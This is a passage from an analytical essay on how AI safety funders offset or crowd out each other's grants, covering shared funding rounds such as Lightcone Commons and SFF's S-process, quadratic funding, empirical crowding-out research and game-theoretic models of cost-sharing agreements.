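This is the giver's dilemma again, but several features of the platform make it harder to exploit. All funders and evaluators can see the funding orders by default. When one funder changes its order or budget, the others can respond, and the round ends only when everyone approves the result. If the smaller funder drops the project at the last minute, the larger one can drop it too, and the smaller one must then either pay for the project or let it go unfunded.

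Such a contest might never settle. Habryka says that if the changes keep cycling, he will arrange a compromise or remove a funder, though he thinks this very unlikely. Once funders have locked in their grants, they have two months to pay, and the platform permanently bans anyone who doesn't. The ban deters funders from breaking promises, but it doesn't deter them from hiding their interest from the start, since they then have no promise to break.

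A funder that follows an evaluator also finds it harder to hide its interest in a project, because the evaluator has ranked the project publicly. The funder would have to override the evaluator or choose another evaluator, whereas a funder that picks projects itself can leave the project out.

The people who run the process know about these weaknesses. On its website, Lightcone Commons calls the proportional split imperfect but "good enough", and says that in nonprofit funding everyone wants to be last. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated grants for SFF four times and was about to do so for the new platform, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that participants can play honestly and expect a good result. He thinks the system can be gamed, but that anyone who tries will be obvious to the others, which defeats the purpose. He credits SFF with getting everyone to agree not to game it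 and shutting out those who try.

This is plausible for evaluators, because they explain their rankings to people who know the same applicants and earn their fee only if funders trust them. It is less plausible for funders. They check the evaluators' work by making the final decision, but nobody above the funders checks theirs. When a funder says it would rather spend its money elsewhere, the others can't easily tell whether that is true.

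Exclusion is also a weak threat when the project is a public good. A funder banned from the platform would lose access to the applications and evaluations, but it would still benefit from safety research the others paid for.

#### Bringing less money to the round

The split counts only what a funder gives away in that round, so a funder can lower its share without hiding anything by paying for its private favourites outside the round. If the smaller funder brings $2 million to the round instead of $5 million, its share of the $3 million project falls from a third to a sixth, and it pays $500,000 instead of $1 million.

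In the first Lightcone round, Tallinn planned to give $10 million and Dustin Moskovitz about $5 million, which is close to the amounts in the example. On a project they both wanted, Tallinn would pay twice as much as Moskovitz. But if the rule also counted what Moskovitz gives through Coefficient, he would pay nearly the whole bill.

There is a case for leaving out the money Coefficient has already spent, because it went to safety work that Tallinn also benefits from. But a funder that brings only its spare money to a shared round will always look like a small funder. The proportional rule seems fairest when funders do a similar share of their giving through the round.

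### Early grants that count towards the round

SFF holds its main round only once a year, so it also gives about 40 "speculators" budgets for faster grants. Each speculator has roughly $400,000 to $500,000, according to Manifund, and the combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. SFF later deducts these *speculation grants* from any grant recommended in the main round, so the applicant receives whichever amount is larger.

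In the 2023 round, the process recommended $402,000 for Rethink Priorities' AI governance team, which had already received $175,000 and so was due another $227,000. The process recommended only $4,000 for the Topos Institute, which had already received $70,000 and kept all of it. The offset rate was 1 for the early grant to Rethink Priorities and about 0.06 for the one to Topos. In cases like Topos, the early funder has made a grant that the round would mostly not have made. This may be a mistake, or making such grants may be the purpose of having speculators.

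Lightcone Commons gives similar budgets to *direct grantors*. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into the grantor's budget. Habryka also encourages funders to increase the budgets of grantors whose choices turn out very well, and to repay part of the money when a project narrowly misses the cutoff for funding. This makes riskier choices more attractive.

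At SFF, a speculation grant is also the usual way into the main round. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, though recommenders can now admit applications without one. SFF's decision to stop all speculation grants to advocacy groups in 2026 was therefore serious. Habryka told Chen that about 25 organisations had been expecting this money, and guessed that the delayed grants came to between $3 million and $10 million. He is not a neutral source, since he said the freeze finally pushed him to start his own platform.

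### What happened in 2026

SFF recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants in its 2026 main round, of which Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. This was the first round in which a second funder came close to matching Tallinn. The Future of Life Institute had joined him in the 2023 round with about $1.5 million, although Manifund calls the 2026 round SFF's first for more than one funder.

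The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 S-Process round had a main track and two specialised tracks, Freedom and Fairness. The fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2026) said the main track would have the largest budget, but the results were very different.

| Source of the recommendation | Expected, $ million | Recommended, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| **Main track** | 10–20 | 13.49 |
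| **Freedom track** | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| **Fairness track** | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| **Synthetic mean recommender** | no estimate | 10.40 |

The last row is an artificial recommender that averages everyone's curves, so the funders can partly follow the group's average opinion. The table shows how much depends on the funders' choice of recommenders. An applicant who planned around the published estimates would have badly misjudged how much money was available for what, as would an outside donor trying to predict φ.

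#### Delays and withdrawn recommendations

Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that administers SFF's rounds, said in September that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company had also declined to handle some applications that the evaluators wanted to fund. It says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

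For disputed cases, the company asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. It now says this panel is only advisory and that its earlier messages wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants. SFF also withdrew one recommendation after the announcement because of the recipient's public statements. The total fell by about $1.4 million within two weeks of publication.

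A late refusal can do more damage in a shared round than at a single foundation. Other funders may have cut their own grants because they expected the round to pay, and may have spent the savings before they hear that it won't. Lightcone Commons doesn't let funders veto each other's grants. It reserves the right to refuse to process a grant through its own nonprofit, but the funder can then send the money directly.

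The recommenders were also short of time. Mowshowitz reports that more than 200 applications remained after the first filter, and that SFF expects recommenders to spend about 30 hours on a round. A recommender who looked at every application would have about nine minutes for each, not counting meetings. He spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt that the process was breaking down. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their field, which should save time, but fewer people will check each ranking for gaming.

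#### Tallinn's conditional pledge

Tallinn promised $10 million to the first Lightcone round on condition that other funders gave another $10 million. The launch post lists tentative amounts from seven others:

| Funder | Planned amount, $ million |
|---|---|
| **Dustin Moskovitz** | about 5 |
| **An anonymous donor** | at least 3 |
| **Another anonymous donor** | at least 2 |
| **Long-Term Future Fund** | about 2 |
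| **ARM Fund** | about 2 |
| **Timothy Telleen-Lawton** | about 0.2 |
| **Andreas Stuhlmüller** | about 0.1 |
| **Total** | 14.3 |

On these figures, the other donors met the condition with $4.3 million to spare. Without Moskovitz's $5 million, their total would have been $9.3 million, and Tallinn could have kept his money. Moskovitz's gift therefore brought in Tallinn's $10 million, an offset rate of −2 for the round as a whole. No other single gift had this effect, because the total would have stayed above $10 million without it.

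That assumes the other six would have given the same amounts regardless. If some joined because Tallinn's offer made the round look likely to succeed, they were responding to him as much as he was to them. Tallinn would probably have given the $10 million to other projects otherwise, perhaps through SFF, so the condition may have affected which projects he funded more than how much he gave.

Tallinn's offer for a new SFF prize has no threshold. The prize will reward AI companies for starting inspections of each other's security. He will contribute at least $5 million, plus $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. The offset rate for those funders is −0.5 until they have given $10 million, which would bring the prize to its maximum of $20 million. Every dollar they give up to that point draws the same match, so no funder has to work out whether their own gift will be the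 one that reaches a threshold.

Habryka had expected the first Lightcone round to total $15 million to $25 million, but by 1 November the platform expected about $45 million. The platform has since announced that the grants are final and published a report on them. Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events, says the funders decided together to give it $275,000. The platform now aims to hold a round every month instead of every three months.

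Its evaluators may also publish their funding orders and show how much of each recommendation the round filled, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*. A donor outside the round could then see which projects are still short of money and who thinks they deserve it.

### When donors gain nothing by lying

These rounds rely on people noticing dishonesty. Some researchers have instead looked for *strategyproof* rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. *Balanced Donor Coordination* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) presents one for donors who want to spread money over several charities in fixed proportions.

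Suppose donors A and B have $6 million each. A wants a research lab and a policy group to receive equal amounts. B wants a news site and the same policy group to receive equal amounts. Each donor values the outcome at the smaller of the two amounts it cares about, because it places no value on money that one recipient gets beyond what the other gets.

If the donors ignore each other, each gives $3 million to each of its two charities. The policy group gets $6 million, while the lab and the news site get $3 million each. Both donors have a value of 3. Under the rule, each donor gives $4 million to the charity that only it supports and $2 million to the policy group. All three charities then receive $4 million, and both donors have a value of 4.

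Neither donor now wants to move its own money, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is also efficient, since raising A's value would take more than $4 million each for the lab and the policy group and leave less than $4 million for the news site. Brandt and colleagues prove that with preferences of this type there is always exactly one equilibrium distribution, and that it is efficient. Donors can reach it without a central organiser by taking turns to adjust their own gifts.

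Brandt and colleagues show that no lie helps, even if several donors plan it together. For example, suppose A pretends to care only about the lab, so that B will have to pay for the policy group. A's $6 million all goes to the lab, B gives $3 million each to the news site and the policy group, and A's true value falls from 4 to 3. A has avoided paying for the policy group, but the lab's extra money is useless to A without more policy work.

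#### Linear preferences

These guarantees depend on donors wanting a balance. Suppose instead that preferences are *linear*, meaning that a dollar to a charity is always worth the same to a donor, however much any charity already has. A values a dollar to the lab at 1 and a dollar to the policy group at 0.8. B values a dollar to the news site at 1 and a dollar to the policy group at 0.8.

Each donor now gives everything to its own favourite, and each gets a value of 6. If both gave everything to the policy group, each would get 12 × 0.8 = 9.6. There is still only one equilibrium, but it is no longer efficient. Each donor would like the other to support the policy group but has no reason to do so itself.

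An organiser could collect the money and choose the distribution that maximises the product of the two donors' values. Brandt and colleagues' rule does this when donations are equal and donors want fixed proportions. Here, the organiser would give all $12 million to the policy group, and each donor would get a value of 9.6.

But now A can gain by lying. If A claims to value the policy group at 0.4 instead of 0.8, the product is largest with $10 million for the policy group and $2 million for the lab. That split is really worth 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 to A and 8 to B. The organiser has compensated A for its falsely low valuation of the policy group.

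The S-process curves lie between these cases. Each extra dollar to an applicant is worth less than the last, but its value doesn't depend on what other applicants get. The funders in the earlier public-good game had preferences like this, and they gave too little to the shared work. So the guarantees for fixed proportions don't apply to the S-process or Lightcone Commons.

Some AI safety work needs both researchers and computing power, and neither can do much without the other. A funder who wants both in a fixed ratio gains little by leaving one of them to other funders. But most funders seem to regard the projects in a round as partial substitutes, which gives each funder a reason to let others pay.

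### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2019) took a different approach in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. They use a subsidy to make donors give as much as they would if they decided jointly. If donors give a project the amounts c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, its total funding is

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

and the subsidy pays the difference between F and what the donors gave. If four donors give $100 each, the project gets (10 + 10 + 10 + 10)² = $1,600, of which $1,200 is subsidy. If one donor gives $400, the project gets $400 and no subsidy. The formula therefore rewards projects that many separate donors support.

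Quadratic funding works because a donor's extra dollar brings in more money when others also give. A small increase in donor i's gift raises the project's total funding F by (√c₁ + … + √cₙ) / √cᵢ per dollar. In the example this is 40 / 10, so another dollar from one donor gives the project about $4. If the subsidy counts as another funder's gift, φ is −3.

Let vᵢ be what a dollar in the project is worth to donor i, compared with a dollar for its own second choice. The donor stops giving when vᵢ multiplied by the increase in F equals 1, so

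vᵢ = √cᵢ / (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)

Adding this over all donors gives v₁ + … + vₙ = 1. At that point, another dollar in the project is worth exactly one dollar to the donors combined, which is the condition for the joint optimum.

#### Who would pay the subsidy

The subsidy grows quickly with the number of donors. If the thirteen main AI safety funders each gave $1 million to one project, the formula would require $169 million, including a $156 million subsidy. An organiser with less money can pay only part of the subsidy. If the organiser pays a quarter of it in the four-donor example, the project gets $700 instead of $1,600. Another dollar from one donor then raises the total by $1.75 instead of $4, so donors give less than they would if they decided jointly.

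Coefficient is the most obvious source of such a subsidy in AI safety. But it would have to distribute by formula a large part of the money it could otherwise grant at its own discretion. It would also have to avoid donating to the round as an ordinary donor, or else compete for its own subsidy.

#### Fake donors and private deals

Quadratic funding also requires the organiser to know which gifts come from separate donors. A $400 gift under one name attracts no subsidy, but the same $400 split equally among four names attracts $1,200. Giving under several names makes no difference under the proportional split at Lightcone Commons. Under quadratic funding, an organiser would have to count Moskovitz's gifts through Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons as coming from one donor.

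Real donors can exploit the formula too. Suppose two donors each have a favourite project that the other doesn't care about. If each gives $100 to its favourite, each project gets $100. If they agree to give $50 to both, each project gets (√50 + √50)² = $200. The donors still spend $200 in total, and the subsidy pays the other $200.

Quadratic funding works best with many donors who don't know each other and can prove their identities. The main AI safety funders are few and talk to each other often, so they could easily agree to trade support for each other's preferred projects. Such a deal would be hard to detect, because the data would look the same if both funders simply liked the projects.

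## What studies show about how much giving is offset

Nobody appears to have measured an offset rate for AI safety, and there seems to be no good estimate of how foundations in any field react to each other's grants. Most of the research is about how private donors respond to government money. Its estimates range from almost complete offset to a slight increase in private giving, and much of that range comes from differences in method.

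### Laboratory experiments

In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) tested the neutrality result with groups of three students. Each student had seven tokens per round and chose how many to put into a shared project. In the only Nash equilibrium, each put in three tokens and earned 61 cents. If all three put in six, each earned $1.09, but a player whose partners put in six could earn $2.10 by putting in nothing.

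In another version, every player had to put in two tokens as a tax. The equilibrium was still three tokens each in total, so players should have cut their voluntary contribution from three tokens to one. On average, players without the tax put in 2.78 tokens, and taxed players added 1.35 on top of the tax. The tax reduced voluntary giving by 1.43 tokens, which makes φ about 0.71.

The students played five games of four rounds each and changed partners after each game. They couldn't talk and never learned who their partners were. Averaging Andreoni's results over the five games shows how φ changed within a game.

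| Round of the game | Tokens without the tax | Tokens with the tax, including it | Offset rate φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2.89 | 3.74 | 0.57 |
| **2** | 2.78 | 3.39 | 0.69 |
| **3** | 2.84 | 3.34 | 0.75 |
| **4** | 2.63 | 2.95 | 0.84 |

One possible reason for the rise is that generosity in round 1 may encourage partners to be generous in later rounds, while round 4 is the last. AI safety funders expect to deal with each other for years, so their situation is more like the early rounds. But φ also rose somewhat with experience, from 0.66 in the players' first game to 0.73 in their last, and professional funders are experienced.

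Part of the gap between 0.71 and 1 may come from the design. Taxed players couldn't put in fewer than two tokens, but 16% of the choices in the untaxed version were zero or one. Raising only those choices to two would add 0.25 tokens to the untaxed average, nearly half the difference between the two groups. The minimum can't explain the whole difference, because taxed players also put in four or more tokens 39% of the time, against 26% for untaxed players. Andreoni suggests that people who like giving worry about being exploited, and that a tax reassures them because everyone else has to contribute too.

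Later experiments found more offset. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found that players offset the tax almost completely. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* changed the groups after every round and used two sizes of compulsory payment. Its results were consistent with full offset in two of three comparisons, but not in the one closest to Andreoni's design.

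These results suggest a φ of roughly 0.7 to 1 when everyone knows exactly what the others have to give and what it is worth to them. Professional funders who read each other's grant announcements are closer to this condition than ordinary donors are. But the students couldn't negotiate, had no other cause to support, and were responding to a tax on themselves. An outside gift does not change the other funders' budgets, which by itself lowers φ in the standard model.

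### Donations after government grants

*Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined the results of earlier research. On average, an extra dollar of government support reduced private donations by 64 cents in experiments, but was associated with a 6-cent increase in nonexperimental data on real donations. About two thirds of all the estimates were negative and one third positive.

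One reason for the difference is that the same events can attract both government grants and private donations. After a hurricane, governments and private donors both give more to relief charities, so grants seem to bring in donations even if each grant discourages some donors. Another reason is that donors often don't know about the grants. A US charity's tax return shows its government income, but it may not be available until after the donor has given.

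De Wit and Bekkers found that studies of subsidies to particular organisations were less likely to find an offset than studies of the government's own spending. In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking reviewed four kinds of theory about how donations respond to government money and concluded that none explains why the results vary so much.

#### Charities that stop asking

*Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) is probably the most informative field study for AI safety. It uses tax returns from 1985 to 2002 for 8,062 American charities, mostly in social services, housing and food aid. In a simple comparison of grants and donations, φ was about −0.03, or slight crowding in.

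To deal with the hurricane problem, the study used the seniority of the state's members of Congress, who influence where federal money goes. Seniority changes a charity's grants without directly changing its donations. φ was 0.76 when estimated from only the part of the grants that seniority predicts. The study then separated the donors' own reaction from the effect of the charity's fundraising.

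| Effect of a $1,000 government grant | Change in the charity's money |
|---|---|
| **The grant itself** | +$1,000 |
| **Donors' direct reaction to the grant** | +$41 |
| **Donations lost because the charity does less fundraising** | −$798 |
| **Money saved on fundraising** | +$141 |
| **Net gain** | +$384 |

Donors hardly reacted to the grant, but the charity responded by spending $141 less on fundraising, which had been bringing in about $5.64 for each dollar spent. Andreoni and Payne think managers dislike fundraising and cut it when they can afford to. Their earlier study found that a $1,000 grant reduced fundraising spending by $265 at arts organisations and by $54 at social service ones.

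The estimate of 0.76 is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.295 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.3. Leaving out one type of charity at a time gives values between 0.55 and 0.77, while adding environmental or youth charities raises φ to about 1.25. Seniority is a fairly weak predictor of grants, and charities got less money when their state's Democratic members were more senior. Andreoni and Payne offer possible explanations for this, but it makes the method harder to trust. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, an updated review, still concludes that there is little evidence of crowding out.

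If the fundraising explanation is right, a funder can reduce the offset. Andreoni and Payne calculate that a charity required to maintain its fundraising would keep its earlier donations and gain slightly from the grant's direct effect. An AI safety funder could similarly ask a grantee to keep applying elsewhere after a large grant. This would help most with funders that wait for applications. Coefficient Giving usually looks for grants itself, so it may notice that a group has enough money whether or not the group asks for more.

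### Gifts that bring in other donors

Some field experiments have found a negative φ. For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002), List and Lucking-Reiley wrote to 3,000 households to raise money for university equipment. They told different households that the university already had different shares of the money it needed, from 10% to 67%. Households told 67% gave nearly six times as much in total as those told 10%. Promising a refund if the campaign fell short raised donations by about 20%.

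A funder's identity can also affect how much others give. Karlan and List (2012), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations to Fund Public Goods?*, tested matching offers with an international development charity. A match from the Gates Foundation raised more than a match from an anonymous donor, and donations stayed higher after the match ended. They suggest that people took the foundation's support as a sign that the charity was good.

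A grant from Coefficient might have the same effect on Anthropic employees who are new to giving and have no time to evaluate research groups. It should matter less to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommenders read the applications themselves. The households in the first experiment also had little reason to think about what the university would do without their donations, whereas a foundation told that a project already has 67% of its money may well ask whether somebody else will pay the rest.

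### When the Against Malaria Foundation stepped aside

The best evidence on large professional funders comes from global health. GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016) follows five places where the Against Malaria Foundation discussed paying for bednets in 2012 or 2013 and then didn't.

| Place | Nets discussed | Who paid instead | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
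| **Nigeria** | 0.5–1.8 million | A major funder, possibly the World Bank | About 2 months |
| **Senegal** | 0.6 million | US President's Malaria Initiative | About 6 months |
| **Sierra Leone** | Over 3 million | Global Fund and several others | 6–9 months |
| **Togo** | 0.5 million | Red Cross and United Nations Foundation | At least 18 months |
| **Cameroon** | 2–12 million | Global Fund and the government | About 3 years |

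In all five places, someone else eventually paid or had agreed to pay, so a yes-or-no count would put φ at 1 every time. GiveWell still concluded that the foundation was not mainly displacing other funders, because the delays were so long. In Sierra Leone, the nets arrived during an Ebola outbreak. Cameroon still had no new nets when malaria cases rose in 2015.

GiveWell didn't turn the delays into an offset rate, but they can be used to estimate one roughly. In GiveWell's *Would other organizations have funded AMF’s bednet distributions if AMF hadn’t?*, the average net lasts about 27 months. If a six-month delay costs a place six months of protection, a gift that prevents the delay adds 6/27, or 22%, of what it paid for. The other 78% would have come anyway. By this method, the offset rate φ is 0.93 in Nigeria, 0.78 in Senegal, 0.72 in Sierra Leone, 0.33 in Togo and 0 in Cameroon, for an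 average of 0.55. If the places are weighted by number of nets, the average is between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on how large the Cameroon distribution would have been.

Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, and they may be unusual. GiveWell notes that whatever deterred the Against Malaria Foundation might also have deterred other funders, in which case φ would be higher for the distributions the foundation did pay for. GiveWell also hadn't established that a lack of money caused every delay.

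The cases show where replacement money comes from. In Senegal, the President's Malaria Initiative used savings from a fall in the price of bed nets. In Sierra Leone, the Global Fund moved money out of other malaria work. Neither case had a single large funder ready to fill gaps. AI safety may differ, because Coefficient could replace almost any other donor if it wanted to.

#### Checks that GiveWell has postponed

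After a critical review of its top charities in 2023, GiveWell decided it should learn more about how its grants affect other funders. It planned to look at more programmes it had nearly funded, to see who paid for them and when. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, most of this work had not begun, because cuts in American aid had changed global health funding so much that GiveWell prioritised other questions. GiveWell has analysed how the Global Fund's support for malaria nets changed in countries where GiveWell started paying for them, but it hasn't published the results.

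GiveWell has also paid an outside organisation $197,000 to interview health ministries, aid agencies and large foundations about why they leave GiveWell's programmes unfunded (GiveWell, *Center for Global Development*, 2024). GiveWell expected a report by February 2025, but its December update gives no findings. It had worried from the start that funders might not speak frankly if their answers could become public. An AI safety version would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse because it is hard to keep anyone anonymous among a dozen main funders.

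GiveWell did check a related guess, that only 5–10% of people would get nets from other sources if there were no distribution campaign. Surveys and conversations with experts suggested that 25–30% of young children would sleep under such nets anyway, which cut the programmes' estimated cost-effectiveness by 20–25%. This is a different quantity from φ, but it suggests that even experienced analysts can misjudge what would have happened otherwise.

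The question has since become more pressing for GiveWell. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a grant that will pay for about two thirds of the net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 to 2029. GiveWell worries that when one funder pays for so much, others will reduce their own commitments, in this round or a later one. Coefficient's share of AI safety funding is not much smaller than two thirds.

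Some of GiveWell's recent grants replace money that the US aid agency USAID had stopped paying. Grantees have to return whatever they haven't spent if USAID resumes funding before the campaign starts, which limits the loss without GiveWell having to predict what USAID will do.

### What grantees and grantmakers report

In 2023, a donor to animal charities asked in an online forum how much of a $1,000 gift to one of them the Animal Welfare Fund would offset. The fund is part of EA Funds and supports many of the same charities. Nobody could give a number, but several charities described their own experiences.

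The head of a Turkish farmed animal advocacy group said that in its first two years, funders were willing to give more than it requested. If an individual had donated then, the group would have asked the fund for less. Later, the fund rarely made grants above $100,000 and gave the group less than it wanted, so further donations helped it grow. This suggests that φ was close to 1 while the group's plans limited its budget, and much lower once the fund's grant size limited it. The group's head didn't know whether the fund also reduced its grants when others gave.

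The founder of Legal Impact for Chickens, a nonprofit then about two years old, said that every gift made the next one easier to raise, because many grantmakers like to see a range of donors and some want a group to have already raised a certain amount. One small grantmaker had turned the group down partly because it had raised too much, but the founder thought the larger gifts the group had attracted outweighed this.

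The donor who asked the question thought that growth could also make φ negative, since a charity that hires someone with a one-off $25,000 gift needs another $25,000 the next year. A commenter expected the reverse, because a charity with an extra month's money in the bank would apply for one month less of funding next time.

These accounts help show how offsetting happens, but they can't establish how large the offsets are. A grantee knows how much it received, but not how much it would have received otherwise. It also has good reason to tell donors that their gifts attract more money. And the groups were young, so their experience may not apply to an established organisation with a stable budget, where a gift might do little except reduce the next funding request.

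Grantmakers think about offsets. In EA Funds' *May 2022 to March 2024*, the Animal Welfare Fund worries that its grant to Animal Empathy Philippines might displace general funding for effective altruism groups in that country. A fund manager has also said that the fund generally pays no more than about half of any group's budget, partly so as not to discourage other funders.

In AI safety, the clearest statements are about funders' rules. Some rules reduce a funder's grant when others give, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's deduction of speculation grants, while others increase it, such as Coefficient's implicit match when a grantee limits Coefficient's share of its funding. No AI safety funder seems to have published how often its grants change in either direction, or by how much.

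### How to measure φ for AI safety

One way to measure the offset is to compare a foundation's grants to groups before and after they received an unexpected outside gift. The comparison also needs similar groups that received no gift, because AI safety budgets have been growing fast. Here is an invented example in which the outside gift averages $200,000.

| Average grant from the foundation | Before | After | Change |
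|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups that received a gift** | $800,000 | $760,000 | −$40,000 |
| **Similar groups that didn't** | $800,000 | $900,000 | +$100,000 |

The foundation cut its grants to the groups with gifts by $40,000. Without the gifts, it would probably have raised those grants by $100,000, as it did others. That makes the total withdrawal $140,000 and φ 0.7. Counting only the cut would make φ 0.2.

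This comparison still underestimates φ if donors choose groups that are about to do well, because the foundation would have increased its grants to those groups by more than the average anyway. This is the hurricane problem again, and it can remain even when a gift surprises the foundation.

A fund could use a lottery to measure how much other funders offset its grants. Suppose it has 40 applicants that it considers about equally good and can afford to give $200,000 each to only 20 of them. It could draw lots to choose the 20, then record what all 40 raise from other funders over the next two or three years. It would need to follow them for that long because a foundation may not react until a grant comes up for renewal.

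Forty groups would be too few to estimate φ precisely. If the money that groups raise elsewhere has a standard deviation of $200,000, after allowing for their earlier budgets, the standard error of φ would be about 0.32 and the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.6 in each direction. A study of that size could probably distinguish full offset from none, but not a φ of 0.3 from one of 0.6. With 200 groups, the interval would shrink to about 0.3 each way. BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund support many individuals and young projects, so they might have enough grantees for a study that large, though their grants are much smaller.

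Foundations could learn more from their own records. A grantmaker could write down the grant it plans to make before looking at what others are giving, then compare the plan with the actual grant. Plans change for other reasons too, so it would also need to record how far its grants drift from the plan when nobody else gives. It would also need to ask grantees what they would have requested without the other donor's gift, because its records won't show an offset that happens before the application arrives.

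Coefficient's records would be the most valuable. But it may not want to publish the result, because a high φ could drive other donors away from whatever it supports, as GiveWell feared in 2015.

Lightcone Commons could calculate some offset rates immediately by removing one funder from a finished round and rerunning the software. In the earlier example, funders with $10 million and $5 million split the cost of a $3 million project two to one. Without the smaller funder, the larger one would pay the whole $3 million, so φ for the smaller funder's $1 million is 1. If the smaller funder instead wants the project to get only $1.5 million, it pays $0.5 million in the round and the larger funder pays $2.5 million. Without the larger funder, the smaller one would pay $1.5 million, which is $1 million more, so φ for the larger funder's money is 0.4. These rates would not account for any interest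 that a funder had hidden, or any grant that somebody outside the round cut afterwards.

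## Whether separate funders leave AI safety work under-provided

In the public-good game, funders who decide separately give less to shared work than they would choose together. Applying that result to AI safety takes five premises:

1. Each funder values the shared work, but also has other uses for its money that its peers don't value.
2. The funders decide separately.
3. A dollar does the same work whoever gives it.
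4. Funders notice what others give and react to it.
5. More money for the shared work always helps.

If all these premises are true, total funding falls below what the funders would choose jointly. Each premise is only partly true of AI safety funders, and some of the exceptions eliminate the shortfall.

### How far the funders' goals overlap

The shortfall depends on funders having causes that the others don't care about. Suppose funders A and B have $10 million each, as before, but each also values the other's own cause, with a weight w. The value to A is then

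ln G + ln x_A + w ln x_B

where G is the total for the shared work and x is what each funder spends on its own cause. The equilibrium stays at $6.67 million, because A still decides only between the shared work and its own cause. But the joint optimum is now G = 20 / (2 + w), because taking money out of either funder's cause costs both of them something.

| Weight on the other funder's cause | Joint optimum, $ million | Equilibrium, $ million | Shortfall, $ million |
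|---|---|---|---|
| **−0.5 (each thinks the other's cause does harm)** | 13.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| **0** | 10 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| **0.5** | 8 | 6.67 | 1.33 |
| **1** | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 |

When w is 1, the funders agree about everything, and their separate decisions produce the best total. If an outsider makes a small gift, they still cut their own combined contributions by two thirds of that amount, but they spend the money on something everybody values just as much.

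Coefficient Giving and the donors who follow its advice are probably near the bottom of the table. Other pairs of funders differ much more in their priorities. Manifund lists speed limits and off-switches for AI among Jaan Tallinn's priorities, while Schmidt Sciences' wider AI portfolio includes work that speeds up AI capabilities. Someone who wants AI development to slow down may think that Schmidt's next use of its money does harm.

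Even funders who work together can disagree sharply. In a 2024 discussion with Dustin Moskovitz, Oliver Habryka wrote that the combined portfolio of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world". Two years later, Moskovitz was one of the first funders of Habryka's platform.

Many people in the field want more funders with independent views. In this model, such funders would make the shortfall larger, because they would value each other's causes less.

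### Funders who expect to meet again

In the public-good game, funders choose only once, but the main AI safety funders interact year after year. Alexander Berger told Smith that Coefficient tries to "share notes" with others in the field and that its work overlaps considerably with the OpenAI Foundation's. Funders who interact repeatedly can make an agreement and keep it, because breaking it would leave them worse off later.

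Suppose A and B agree to give $5 million each every year, which is the joint optimum when w is 0. If A breaks the agreement, its best choice is to give $2.5 million. B then finds out, and both return permanently to the equilibrium.

| | Shared work, $ million | A's own cause, $ million | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both keep the agreement** | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| **A breaks it, for one year** | 7.5 | 7.5 | 56.25 |
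| **Every year after that** | 6.67 | 6.67 | 44.4 |

The value to A is the logarithm of the product. Breaking the agreement gains A ln(56.25 / 50), or 0.118, in the first year. It then costs A ln(50 / 44.4), which is also 0.118, in every later year. Let δ be the weight A gives to next year compared with this year, including the chance that the arrangement will still matter by then. A does better to keep its promise if

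δ + δ² + δ³ + … ≥ 1

which is true when δ is at least 0.5.

If B needs T years to notice, A gains for T years before it loses anything, and the condition becomes δᵀ ≥ 0.5. Suppose there is a 25% chance each year that transformative AI arrives or one of the funders runs out of money, so that δ is at most 0.75. At δ = 0.75, A has reason to keep its promise if B would notice within two years, but not if B would take three.

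In this model, ten funders need a δ of only about 0.35 to sustain an agreement, because they have more to lose if it collapses. Small groups are often said to cooperate more easily, and a dozen funders differ from several thousand Anthropic employees in that they can see who broke the agreement.

Funders can't always quickly see what other funders are giving. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) notes that Open Philanthropy's public grants database generally leaves out money it advises for donors other than Good Ventures, so the database gives an increasingly inaccurate picture of Open Philanthropy's work.

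The threat to stop giving is also weak when one funder is much richer. In the earlier example of one funder with $40 million and ten with $10 million each, the small funders give nothing in equilibrium. The large funder gains from an agreement in which the small ones contribute. But if it broke the agreement, they could only go back to giving nothing, and the large funder would still pay for $20 million of shared work.

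Shared funding rounds partly substitute for an agreement to share costs, since funders see each other's plans before they pay. But most of the money is outside those rounds, and Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation have announced no arrangement to share costs with each other.

### Money that only some donors can give

Dollars are least interchangeable in policy work, partly for legal reasons. Under US tax law, a nonprofit registered as a 501(c)(3) can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can lobby without limit, but donors can't deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

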